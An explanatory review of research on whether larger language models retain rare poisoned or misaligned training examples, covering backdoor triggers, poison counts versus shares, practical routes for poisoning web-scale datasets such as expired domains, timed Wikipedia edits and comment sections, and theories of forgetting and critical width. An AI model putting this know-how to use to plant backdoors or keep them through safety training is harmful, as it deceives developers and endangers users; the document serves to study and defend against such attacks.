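# Does scale make rare poisoned or misaligned training examples more persistent?

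## Rare training examples, poisoning and the meaning of persistence

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from far more examples than anyone can read. Some of those examples teach bad behaviour. An attacker may have planted them, which researchers call data poisoning, or the people and programs that select the data may have missed them. Either way they are rare, perhaps a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions. Developers keep building larger models, and it is not obvious whether a larger model is more or less likely to still show the bad behaviour when people use it.

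Scale could either weaken or strengthen the effect of a few bad training examples. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same few examples make up a smaller share of it and should have less influence. But larger models also have more capacity to store oddities and need fewer examples to learn something. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention both considerations in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* before presenting their experiments.

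Each intuition has some evidence behind it. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of open models built for studying memorisation, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A password that occurred once in the smaller body of text left a stronger trace than the same password in the larger one, which is an example of dilution. Yet Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory in which larger networks might retain rare lessons better because training on common material stops overwriting them. Learning a password seen once is different from learning a lesson repeated 250 times, so these results may be compatible. Checking whether they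 are requires precise definitions of "learn", "persist" and "larger".

### How a network learns an example and loses it again

Training consists of a long series of gradient updates. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network predicts them badly. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Write θ for the parameters, η for the size of the step and $g_A$ for the gradient on batch A. The update is then

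$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_A$$

All examples share the same parameters, so a step taken for batch A also changes the predictions on another batch B. For a small step, the loss on B changes by roughly $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the loss on each batch. B's loss therefore falls when the gradients point in similar directions and stays about the same when they are at right angles. When they point in opposing directions, the step for A undoes part of what the network had learned from B, which is called interference. What the network learns from a rare example in one update has to survive thousands of later updates from batches that contain nothing like it.

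Developers apply these updates in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning often follows, rewarding answers that pass some check. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

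Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in an intermediate stage called midtraining. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, and their preference training used 270,000 pairs of answers. Later training therefore contains relatively little text that could displace what a model learned in pretraining, though that text bears much more directly on how an assistant behaves.

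### Backdoors and how to count them

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature of the input is present. That feature is the trigger. Suppose somebody publishes 300 web pages on which the made-up word "brindlewick" occurs, and after the word each page carries on in German. A model that trains on these pages might learn to answer in German whenever a prompt contains "brindlewick" and in English at all other times. Ordinary testing would miss this, because no ordinary test contains the word. (Souly and colleagues used a switch from English to German in some of their real experiments. It does no harm, and it is easy to measure before post-training.)

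The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents, and the poison share is their fraction of all the training data. In this example, the count is 300 and each document has 1,000 tokens, for a total of 300,000 poisoned tokens. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of data grows in proportion to the model's size. A model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and the poison share is 0.0015%. A model ten times larger trains on 200 billion tokens, and the share drops to 0.00015% even though the count is still 300. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models and a partner in the work by Souly and colleagues, objects to measuring attacks by share because, at a fixed percentage, experiments on large models would assume more poisoned text than an attacker could plausibly produce.

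The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoored behaviour appears. If the model answers 80 of 100 "brindlewick" prompts in German, the rate is 80%. A model that answers everything in German would also have a high rate, so Souly and colleagues recorded how often their models stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when a similar-looking word replaced it.

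Reported success rates depend on how successes are counted. In the main results of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) run every prompt 32 times and count a success if the behaviour appears at least once. Under that rule, a behaviour with a 5% chance on each independent attempt would score about 81% (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). There is a case for the rule, since a deployed model has many users and an attacker may need only one success, but the resulting rates are not directly comparable with single-attempt rates from other studies.

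### Bad data with and without an attacker

Planted backdoors require an attacker, but much bad data gets into training sets by accident. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario called imperfect curation, in which a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news but inadvertently trains it on articles that lean to one side. Harmful demonstrations can get in the same way. These are training examples that show the model giving a harmful answer, such as a detailed reply to a request it should have refused. A harmful demonstration may carry a trigger, but one that merely slipped through curation normally will not. Without a trigger, the behaviour it teaches can show up on ordinary prompts, where testers might see it and safety fine-tuning might correct it.

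A sparse misaligned signal is a small amount of training data that pushes a model towards broadly bad behaviour, beyond what the examples themselves show. The idea rests on *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code. The number of bad examples is a poor guide to the effect of such data, because it also matters which examples are used. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a set of bad examples produced misaligned behaviour at a rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% of the same set produced only 20%.

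### Four questions inside the word "persistent"

In a review of the field, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define persistence as a poison's continued effect "despite exposure to new conditions". Under that heading they put further training on clean data, deliberate defences, and use on a different task. As a label for a literature this works. For a question about model size it is too coarse, because size could help a behaviour past one of these hurdles and do nothing for it at another. At least four questions need separate answers:

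1. Does the model learn the behaviour at all? After all 300 pages, does "brindlewick" produce German?
2. Does the model retain the behaviour while mixed training continues? Poisoned pages arrive far apart, and the lesson of one has to last until the next.
3. Does the behaviour survive later training on unrelated data, with no more poisoned pages and nobody trying to remove it?
4. Does the behaviour survive training aimed against it, such as safety fine-tuning that penalises unrequested German?

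The second question concerns retention. The third concerns persistence in the strict sense, which is whether a behaviour lasts after the examples that taught it stop. Huang and colleagues' theory is about retention. In their experiments, small networks briefly learned a rare task and lost it before it next appeared, while large ones kept more of it and built on it. This doesn't guarantee that large networks will keep what they learned once the training data changes, because new material can also produce strong updates.

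Souly and colleagues trained the German backdoor into a model of 6.9 billion parameters until the attack success rate was near 100%, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean examples beforehand, even though every mixture had looked equally successful before the clean training began. In one run the rate dropped sooner than in another but was higher later on. With only three such runs, they rightly decline to name a cause, but the runs are enough to show that near-perfect learning of a behaviour does not determine how long it will last.

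Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to one model's pretraining data, making up about 1% of the tokens. The model then chose the misaligned option in 51% of test scenarios, against 45% for a model without the extra documents. (On a second set of scenarios, for which they had written no matching documents, the two models tied at 40%.) After identical post-training, the order reversed, and the model with the extra documents scored better than the one without.

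The distinction also helps in interpreting claims about model size. Bowen and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour models learn from fine-tuning, which addresses the first question. They also say that sleeper-agent behaviour, a backdoor triggered by a condition such as a date, is harder to remove from larger models, but that claim concerns the fourth question and cites other researchers' work.

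### What grows when a model grows

Scale here means the number of parameters. A study of scale can enlarge the model alone or, as developers usually do, enlarge the model and its training data together. If the data grows too, the number of poisoned examples and their share of it cannot both stay fixed, so the experimenter must also choose which to hold constant.

| Design | Poison count as the model grows | Poison share as the model grows | Example |
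|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | Constant | Constant | Hu and colleagues |
| Larger model, more data, fixed count | Constant | Falls | Souly and colleagues |
| Larger model, more data, fixed share | Rises | Constant | Graf and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put each model through clean post-training. The backdoor made the model carry out an action chosen by the attacker. In the most effective version, the attack success rate after post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, under the 32-attempt rule.

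In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. At the same poison share, the largest model therefore saw about twenty times as much poison as the smallest. The poison contained no trigger and favoured one brand over a rival. At a share of 0.1%, it shifted brand preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest pretrained models. After clean supervised fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, so the surviving fraction fell from about 40% to under 15%. At the lowest share tested, 0.001%, about 2 points remained in both models, so the absolute decline with scale is clear only with heavier poisoning.

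The treatment of data may not explain the whole disagreement. One team planted a triggered action and the other a general preference, and their documents and post-training also differed. Hu and colleagues kept the data fixed at 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for their smallest model and 25 for their largest, so the small models trained far longer for their size. Varying model size and data independently would better separate their effects. *Hubble* does this for memorised text, and Souly and colleagues did it in part by also training their two smallest sizes on half and double the compute-optimal amount of data.

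### How poison reaches web-scale data

Poisoning is a practical concern because outsiders can get data into training sets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Many image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, and when a listed site's registration lapses, whoever buys it controls what later downloaders receive. By spending $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. Wikipedia reaches training sets through periodic snapshots taken at predictable times, so a well-timed edit stays in the snapshot even if editors revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents if there were no other obstacles, but they expected editing limits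 and bans to keep a real attacker below that.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the image route and found none. They had warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six added cryptographic fingerprints, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. But in one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched their originals, so a strict check would reject many harmless files.

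Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training corpus, however. Most of the text comes from general web crawls, and programs then extract the text and filter it heavily. Graf and colleagues asked how much of what a stranger posts in public comment sections would come through, and they simulated the posting so as not to touch real sites. They estimated the chance as a product:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

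They detected comments on 3.4% of roughly 182,000 crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The 0.13% also assumes an attacker who tries every page, and it may be too high because a page that displays comments may still block automated posting. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the crawler stores the page before the advert loads.

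Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against data collectors. In the January to June 2026 crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets draw, they found 564 distinct documents from three sources of this output, all run by the tools' own developers. One page from early 2025 had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus. That page and nearly all of the documents came from crawler traps, which generate endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time. Only 14 documents came from a service that writes plausible but faulty text and code to corrupt the models that train on it.

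## Why width decides whether a rare task is kept

Larger language models manage some tasks on which smaller ones never rise above chance. One explanation is that larger models need fewer examples, in which case a small model should catch up if it trains for long enough. A standard formula for a language model's loss gives some reason to doubt that. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data, the loss is roughly

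$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves the middle one, so a small enough model never reaches the loss of a much larger one. Huang and colleagues wanted to know which part of the data the small model fails to learn, and why. They built a toy problem simple enough to solve exactly.

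### Features compete for a limited width

Each input in the toy problem is a list of random numbers (1,024 of them in the experiments). A feature is a direction in the space of such lists, and in each task the model must report how far the input extends along several features. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of feature $j$ of task $k$ is how much the task's average squared error falls once the model captures that feature. Task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training examples. All features are at right angles to one another, and no two tasks share any.

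The model's encoder compresses the input to $N$ numbers, where $N is the width, and a decoder turns these numbers into an answer. Each task has its own decoder, but all tasks share the encoder, which has room for only $N$ features. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that even their small models could learn individually, so a small model that fails on a task in the mixture could have learned it if trained on that task alone.

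Their first result (Theorem 3) determines which features the encoder keeps. Write $U$ for the $N$ directions that the encoder reads and $b_{k,j}$ for the direction of each feature. With the best possible decoders, the average loss over the mixture is

$$L(U) = \sum_{k,j} u_{k,j}\left(1 - \|U^\top b_{k,j}\|^2\right)$$

Here $u_{k,j} = \pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's utility (its frequency times its strength), and $\|U^\top b_{k,j}\|^2$ is the fraction of the feature that the encoder captures, between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when the encoder captures the most total utility. Ky Fan's maximum principle, a standard result in linear algebra, shows that this happens when the encoder's $N$ directions line up with the $N$ features of highest utility. The remaining features contribute nothing to the model's answers.

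Suppose task A makes up 95% of the examples and task B 5%, and in both tasks the strengths of the features fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Task A's utilities are then 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while task B's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A model of width 4 learns only task A's four strongest features. A model of width 5 also learns B's strongest feature, because its utility is higher than that of A's fifth. Feature strength therefore matters as well as rarity, and a task that spreads its signal over many weak features is also hard for a narrow model to learn, even if the task is fairly common.

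### The critical width

Theorem 3 describes the best encoder, but training proceeds by small steps and could get stuck elsewhere. Huang and colleagues therefore ask what happens when a model that has learned only common tasks meets a rare feature $b_r$, with frequency $\pi_r$ and strength $\lambda_r$. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the utilities of the common features in descending order. A model of width $N$ holds the first $N$, and the weakest of these has utility $\mu_N$. Now tilt the direction that holds this weakest feature towards $b_r$ by an angle $\varphi$. The loss changes by

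$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\,\sin^2\varphi$$

If the common feature has the higher utility, the tilt raises the loss and training undoes it. If the rare feature has the higher utility, the tilt lowers the loss and training continues in that direction until the rare feature has replaced the common one. The changeover comes at the critical width (Proposition 6),

$$N_r^{\mathrm{crit}} = \min\{N : \mu_N \le \pi_r\lambda_r\}$$

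Suppose the common utilities fall as $1/i^2$. A rare feature of strength 1 that appears in one example in 10,000 has a utility of $10^{-4}$, which equals $1/N^2$ at a critical width of $N = 100$. If the feature appears in one example in 1,000,000, the critical width is 1,000. A hundredfold drop in frequency therefore raises the critical width only tenfold. The size of this increase depends only on how fast the common utilities fall. If they fell as $1/i$, the same two features would need widths of 10,000 and 1,000,000.

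Strength matters as much as frequency. By analogy, a poisoned document resembles a strong feature if the model would otherwise give its continuation a very low probability. Learning it reduces the loss a lot each time it appears, so it needs fewer appearances. If the training data grow tenfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poison's utility falls tenfold and, with common utilities of $1/i^2$, the critical width rises by a factor of about 3.2.

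### One neuron, two tasks

The smallest version of the theory has one neuron and two tasks, each with a single feature of strength 1. The neuron can point in only one direction, at an angle $\varphi$ from the common task's feature towards the rare one, so it captures a fraction $\sin^2\varphi$ of the rare signal. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the angle to $\varphi - \eta\sin 2\varphi$ on the common task and to $\varphi + \eta\sin 2\varphi$ on the rare task. These changes are equal and opposite, but training takes more steps on the common task.

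For small angles, $\sin 2\varphi \approx 2\varphi$, so each common step multiplies the angle by about $1 - 2\eta$. After $G$ common steps in a row,

$$\varphi_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\varphi_0$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, about 37% of the angle is left after 50 common updates and about 0.005% after 500. The captured signal shrinks faster, to 14% after 50 updates, because it depends on the square of the angle when the angle is small. If the next rare example arrives after 500 updates, the model has to learn the rare task again almost from scratch.

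A second neuron stops this decay. Once one neuron points exactly along the common feature, the common task has no error left, and its gradient is zero whatever the other neuron does. A rare example can then tilt the second neuron slightly, and the tilt will still be there when the next rare example arrives, however many updates come between them. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, where the common task supplied 90% of the examples, a single neuron settled on the common task, but when there were two, each specialised in a different task.

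A model that keeps the tilt may still learn the rare task slowly. In the two-neuron case, each rare update multiplies the tangent of the angle by about $e^{2\eta}$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting angle of 0.01 radians, the model needs about 230 rare updates to capture half of the rare signal. That number depends on the step size and the starting angle, but not on how many common updates occur in between. This is the toy theory's nearest equivalent to an attack that depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the training data, though it requires a network that has fitted the common material perfectly and still has spare capacity.

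Most networks would fall between these two cases, with some room for the rare feature but no direction that is entirely free. In these networks, added width slows forgetting even when the model is still too narrow to learn the rare task permanently. When a rare example tilts the direction that holds the weakest common feature, $G$ steps of common updates multiply the angle by about $e^{-2\eta\mu_N G}$. With utilities of $1/i^2$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a model of width 10 still has 90% of the angle after 500 common updates, while a model of width 1 has almost none. But if the rare feature's utility is only $10^{-4}$, the model of width 10 will still eventually lose the feature, because the rare updates add less to the angle than the common ones remove.

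The formula also predicts persistence in the strict sense, which is how long the rare feature lasts after the poisoned examples stop. The feature's utility is then zero, so only the decay is left. Under the same assumptions, the angle halves in about 3,500 updates at width 10 and in about 350,000 at width 100. This prediction holds only if later training repeats the common tasks that the model has already learned, and post-training mostly does not repeat them.

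### How much the common tasks still push

Huang and colleagues also bound the total gradient from the common tasks (Theorem 4). The bound depends on the residual $\delta_F$, the part of the common tasks' signal that the model has not yet captured:

$$\|G_F(U)\| \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F(U)}$$

The left-hand side is the size of the common-task gradient on the encoder. The bound holds because that gradient contains a factor that removes everything the encoder already represents, so only signal the encoder has not yet captured can change it. The bound scales with the square root of the residual, so the residual has to fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold.

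Increasing the width can make the bound as small as one likes (Corollary 5). For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $N_F(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest width at which the common features that do not fit have a total utility of at most $\varepsilon$. For any model at least that wide, there is an encoder with a residual of at most $\varepsilon$ and a common-task gradient of at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\varepsilon}$. With utilities of $1/i^2$, the leftover utility is about 0.01 at width 100 and 0.001 at width 1,000, so the gradient bound falls from about 0.2 to about 0.06.

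These two results support the claim that common tasks produce little gradient in large models, but they matter less to the argument than the critical width does, because they only set upper limits. Even a very narrow model has a common-task gradient of exactly zero at its best encoder, despite a large residual, because no change to the encoder would improve it. The rare task runs into trouble when a rare example moves the encoder away from that point. The common tasks then push the encoder back, with a strength that depends on $\mu_N$, the utility of the feature that the rare one would displace.

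### The synthetic experiments

To test the ranking by utility, Huang and colleagues trained models of different widths on 32 tasks at once, with task frequency falling as a power of rank. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with fresh random inputs at each step. The loss on each task closely matched the prediction, and wider models improved mainly on the rarer tasks. In the cleanest test, every task had a single feature of equal strength. The theory predicts that the $k$-th most common task then needs a width of exactly $k$, and the measured transitions matched this to within the spacing of the widths they tried.

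Even in runs extended to a million steps, the narrow models' error on tasks that did not fit stayed near that of a model that always guesses the average. The ranking also held when the tasks differed in complexity, with some needing two features to cover 90% of their signal and others needing twelve. In those runs, utility predicted the order in which the models learned the tasks, but frequency alone no longer did.

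In the experiment most relevant to rare poison, Huang and colleagues varied how long models trained without seeing the rarest task. They withheld it for $G$ steps, then returned it in one concentrated batch, with enough examples to keep its overall frequency the same. At the longest gap, 1,280 steps, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch belonged to the rare task. In narrow models, the rare signal jumped at each such batch and fell almost to zero before the next, while in wider models it accumulated.

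Longer gaps between injections of rare examples lowered the final rare signal at every width, but much more steeply in the narrow models. Forgetting may not explain all of that drop. Training clipped large gradients and used an optimiser that rescales its steps, so a model probably learns less from one update with 400 rare examples than from twenty updates with 20 each. The curves between injections are better evidence of forgetting, since they show the signal decaying while no rare examples arrive. Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models of up to 4 billion parameters.

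### Gradient starvation and zero-sum learning

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already described another way common material can stop a network from learning something rare. It introduced the term gradient starvation for what can happen when two features predict the same answer. Suppose every picture of a dog has feature 1 and only one in ten also has feature 2. Once the network recognises dogs by feature 1, its loss on these pictures is nearly zero, and so is the gradient it would need to learn feature 2. When a simplified network is 99.99% confident in identifying dogs by feature 1, it is at most 72% confident about a dog that shows only feature 2.

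In an experiment from the same work, researchers brightened all the dogs in a training set of photographs, darkened all the cats, and trained an ordinary image classifier on the result. The classifier scored 100% on test pictures with the same alteration and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and ears were still in every training picture, but brightness was already enough to predict the labels.

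*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines this formally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The proof that this happens assumes an infinitely wide network, so extra width does not prevent starvation, although it does prevent overwriting in the theory of Huang and colleagues. A starved feature never receives much gradient because the network already fits the same examples using other features, whereas an overwritten feature does receive gradient, but updates from other examples then undo its effect.

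Starvation could affect a backdoor too. If all the poisoned pages share a conspicuous writing style as well as the trigger, the network may rely on the style and learn little about the trigger. A larger network would not necessarily learn the trigger any better.

Zero-sum learning is closer to overwriting. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that the loss falls quickly at first and then slows down abruptly. They traced the slowdown to examples whose gradients oppose each other, so that the model improves on some tokens only by getting worse on others. To measure this, they compared the net change in loss with the sum of the individual changes:

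$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$. If one token improves by 3 units and another worsens by 2, the net gain is 1 out of a total movement of 5, and $D$ is 0.8. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts the rate of improvement tenfold. The individual changes also got smaller, but this reduced the rate only by a further factor of 1.5.

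After the slowdown, larger models had less of this cancellation. The explanation is more complicated than in the toy theory, because gradient opposition averaged over all parameters was worse in larger models. However, Mircea and colleagues found that larger models had more parameters with low opposition, and they suggest that these parameters leave more directions in which many tokens can improve together. They studied ordinary text without separating rare material from common. Their results make it more plausible that scale reduces interference in real language models, but don't show that this helps models learn or keep rare material.

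Both accounts depend on spare capacity, which a large model does not necessarily have. In concurrent work, Marek, Cho and Qiu (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) pretrained a small model on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it further on Spanish. Penalizing the model for drifting away from text it had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting, except when the model had trained so long that it was close to capacity and could not learn new material without losing old material. A model's size relative to how much it has already learned may therefore predict whether poisoned examples persist better than size alone.

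### Where language models depart from the toy problem

The toy model is linear, meaning its answers are weighted sums of its inputs. It learns which features to represent, so it is less restricted than the many theoretical models that use fixed random features and train only the final layer. Still, a real network combines features in ways no linear model can, and it can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap slightly. So a critical width of 100 in the toy problem does not correspond to 100 units in a language model.

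Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, examined how nonlinearity affects backdoors. They solved a small classifier with one quadratic neuron to find how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) for an attack to work at a given poison share. Cutting that share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times stronger in the linear version, but only about 3.2 times stronger when the neuron can align with the trigger. Experiments on three standard small-image datasets showed the same advantage for attacks on networks that learn their features.

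A linear theory may therefore underestimate how easily a small share of poison takes hold. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models, but the two results do not match closely. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, a smaller share of poison requires a stronger trigger, so an attacker who kept the trigger fixed would eventually fail as the share fell. They also did not vary the width of the network, so the claim about scale remains untested.

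Another simplification is that the correct answers in the toy problem contain no randomness, so a wide enough model can fit the common tasks perfectly, after which they produce no gradient. Text is never fully predictable, so even a model that has learned everything it can about English will still make prediction errors, and each error produces a gradient. These gradients cancel on average, but not exactly within each batch. The resulting small random updates could slowly erase a rare feature, and the theorems do not cover this because they concern only the average gradient.

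The toy model's most important assumption for harmful data is that the training program always identifies the task and selects the matching decoder. Two tasks can therefore require completely different answers to the same input without conflict. A language model has a single output for all tasks and must infer from the text what kind of answer to give.

### What a trigger changes

A trigger supplies some of the missing information. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoored model as supporting two tasks and switching between them when the trigger is present. Unlike the tasks in the toy problem, both use the same output. In the earlier example, "continue in English" and "continue in German" would be contradictory answers to the same prompt, but the trigger "brindlewick" lets the model distinguish the two cases.

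In a linear model, the gradient on a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If the trigger lies in a direction that clean examples never use, that input is zero for every clean example, so clean training doesn't change the weight and the model keeps what it learned about the trigger. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a related result for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. When clean data leave some directions unused, an attacker can place a trigger there, and the learner ends up with "two classifiers in one". The number of poisoned examples sufficient to guarantee that the attack succeeds does not grow with the number of clean examples.

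Manoj and Blum's theory ties vulnerability to backdoors to spare capacity, which they define as the number of unusual groups of inputs that a classifier could label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary data. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction can serve as a trigger. This agrees with the idea that size makes backdoors possible, but it does not show that a larger model needs fewer poisoned examples. In their bound, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success rises as the family of classifiers becomes more flexible. Their result also concerns only the final classifier and leaves out the order of training examples, so it does not model the decay between sightings.

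Some experiments on image models support the view that a backdoor is a separate task. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that, in ordinary supervised training, trigger strength had little effect on accuracy on clean images. The models seemed to learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples and everything else from the clean ones. They also learned the backdoor much faster than the rest, presumably because a fixed patch is simpler than the varied appearance of real objects.

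*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found a similar separation in the parameters of large image models. The researchers trained a backdoored model a little further on triggered images, recorded how its parameters changed, and then moved the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. This removed the backdoor and left the model's other knowledge intact. Separation may therefore shield a backdoor from clean training that never touches it, but it also helps a defender who can produce triggered examples isolate the backdoor and remove it.

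In a language model the separation can only be partial, because a prompt with a trigger is still mostly ordinary text and the model processes it with the same layers it uses for everything else. Width could matter in those shared layers in the way Huang and colleagues describe.

Without a trigger, a harmful demonstration conflicts directly with refusals of the same request. Suppose a request appears 10,000 times in training, 9,999 times with a refusal and once with a harmful answer, and nothing in the request distinguishes the cases. Language models learn by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and the loss is lowest when the probability of the harmful answer equals its share of the examples, here 0.01%. A wider model has the same optimum, because extra capacity can't resolve a disagreement between examples with identical inputs.

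Seddik and Seddik's classifier gives the same result when the trigger's strength is set to zero. For a linear classifier that is about 97.7% accurate, their formula implies that flipping the labels on 0.1% of one class raises that class's error rate of 2.28% by roughly 0.01 percentage points. The increase is proportional to the share of flipped labels.

However, real examples seldom disagree about exactly the same input. A large model might memorise the wording of the one request that received a harmful answer and give that answer to few other requests. The relevant fraction is the share of harmful answers among requests that the model treats as alike, which can be far higher than their share of the whole training set. If almost no clean example covers the subject of a harmful demonstration, that subject can separate the demonstration from the rest of the data much as a trigger would.

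## Evidence that larger models retain rare material

To test whether language models behave like the toy problem, Huang and colleagues mixed invented tasks into ordinary pretraining text. They used OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, at five sizes from roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models differed almost entirely in width, from 64 to 4,096 units per layer, although the smallest also had half as many layers as the others. All five trained on the same text in the same order, for up to 210 billion tokens. The invented tasks were harmless and involved no triggers or refusals, so the results concern rare material in general.

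### Two invented tasks and how often they appeared

The researchers picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a label token that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. The tokens' ordinary meanings don't help with either task. A model could memorise individual pairs, but only half of the 10,000 pairs were available for training, so high accuracy on the other half shows that the model has learned the structure of the task.

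Each example consists of three tokens and an end-of-document marker, which replace the first four tokens of a training sequence. Huang and colleagues give the frequencies as bare numbers, from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so anyone comparing them with a poison share has to work out the unit first. For the comparison task, a batch contains 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. One example per batch is then one per 4.2 million tokens, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is the figure they give for that rate. The unit must be examples per training token. (The top of the range doesn't fit. They describe it as about 1,000 examples per batch, which would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for comparison and about 10⁻³ for addition, which used shorter sequences.)

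Each example is four tokens long, so one per batch is about 0.0001% of all tokens, close to the 0.00015% share in the larger version of the "brindlewick" example. The number of appearances is very different, however. A full run contains about 50,000 examples at one per batch, and 5,000 at the rarest setting of one every ten batches. Souly and colleagues used far fewer poisoned documents, about 250, but each was much longer than four tokens. The OLMo runs are therefore useful for testing the mechanism, but not for estimating a poisoning threshold.

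### What the larger models learned

Larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks much better than smaller models did, and on the comparison task this held for unseen pairs as well as training pairs. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, including two that occur naturally in web text: adding two small numbers, and following "it has increased from X" with a number larger than X. On modular addition, grokking occurred only in larger models that saw the task frequently. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly.

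Huang and colleagues then repeated the toy experiment on spacing, injecting one example every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task. As before, some of this effect may come from packing many examples into one update. In runs with 100 examples every 100 batches, the loss on the task fell further in larger models.

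They also looked for the solutions inside the models. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the 100 tokens lay in order along a single direction in the first layer. When the researchers copied a token's position along that direction from one example into another, the model's answer changed accordingly 96% of the time, so the model was using this ordering to answer. For addition, they counted Fourier modes, which are wave-like patterns suited to numbers that wrap around. Larger models and models that had seen more examples contained more of these task features.

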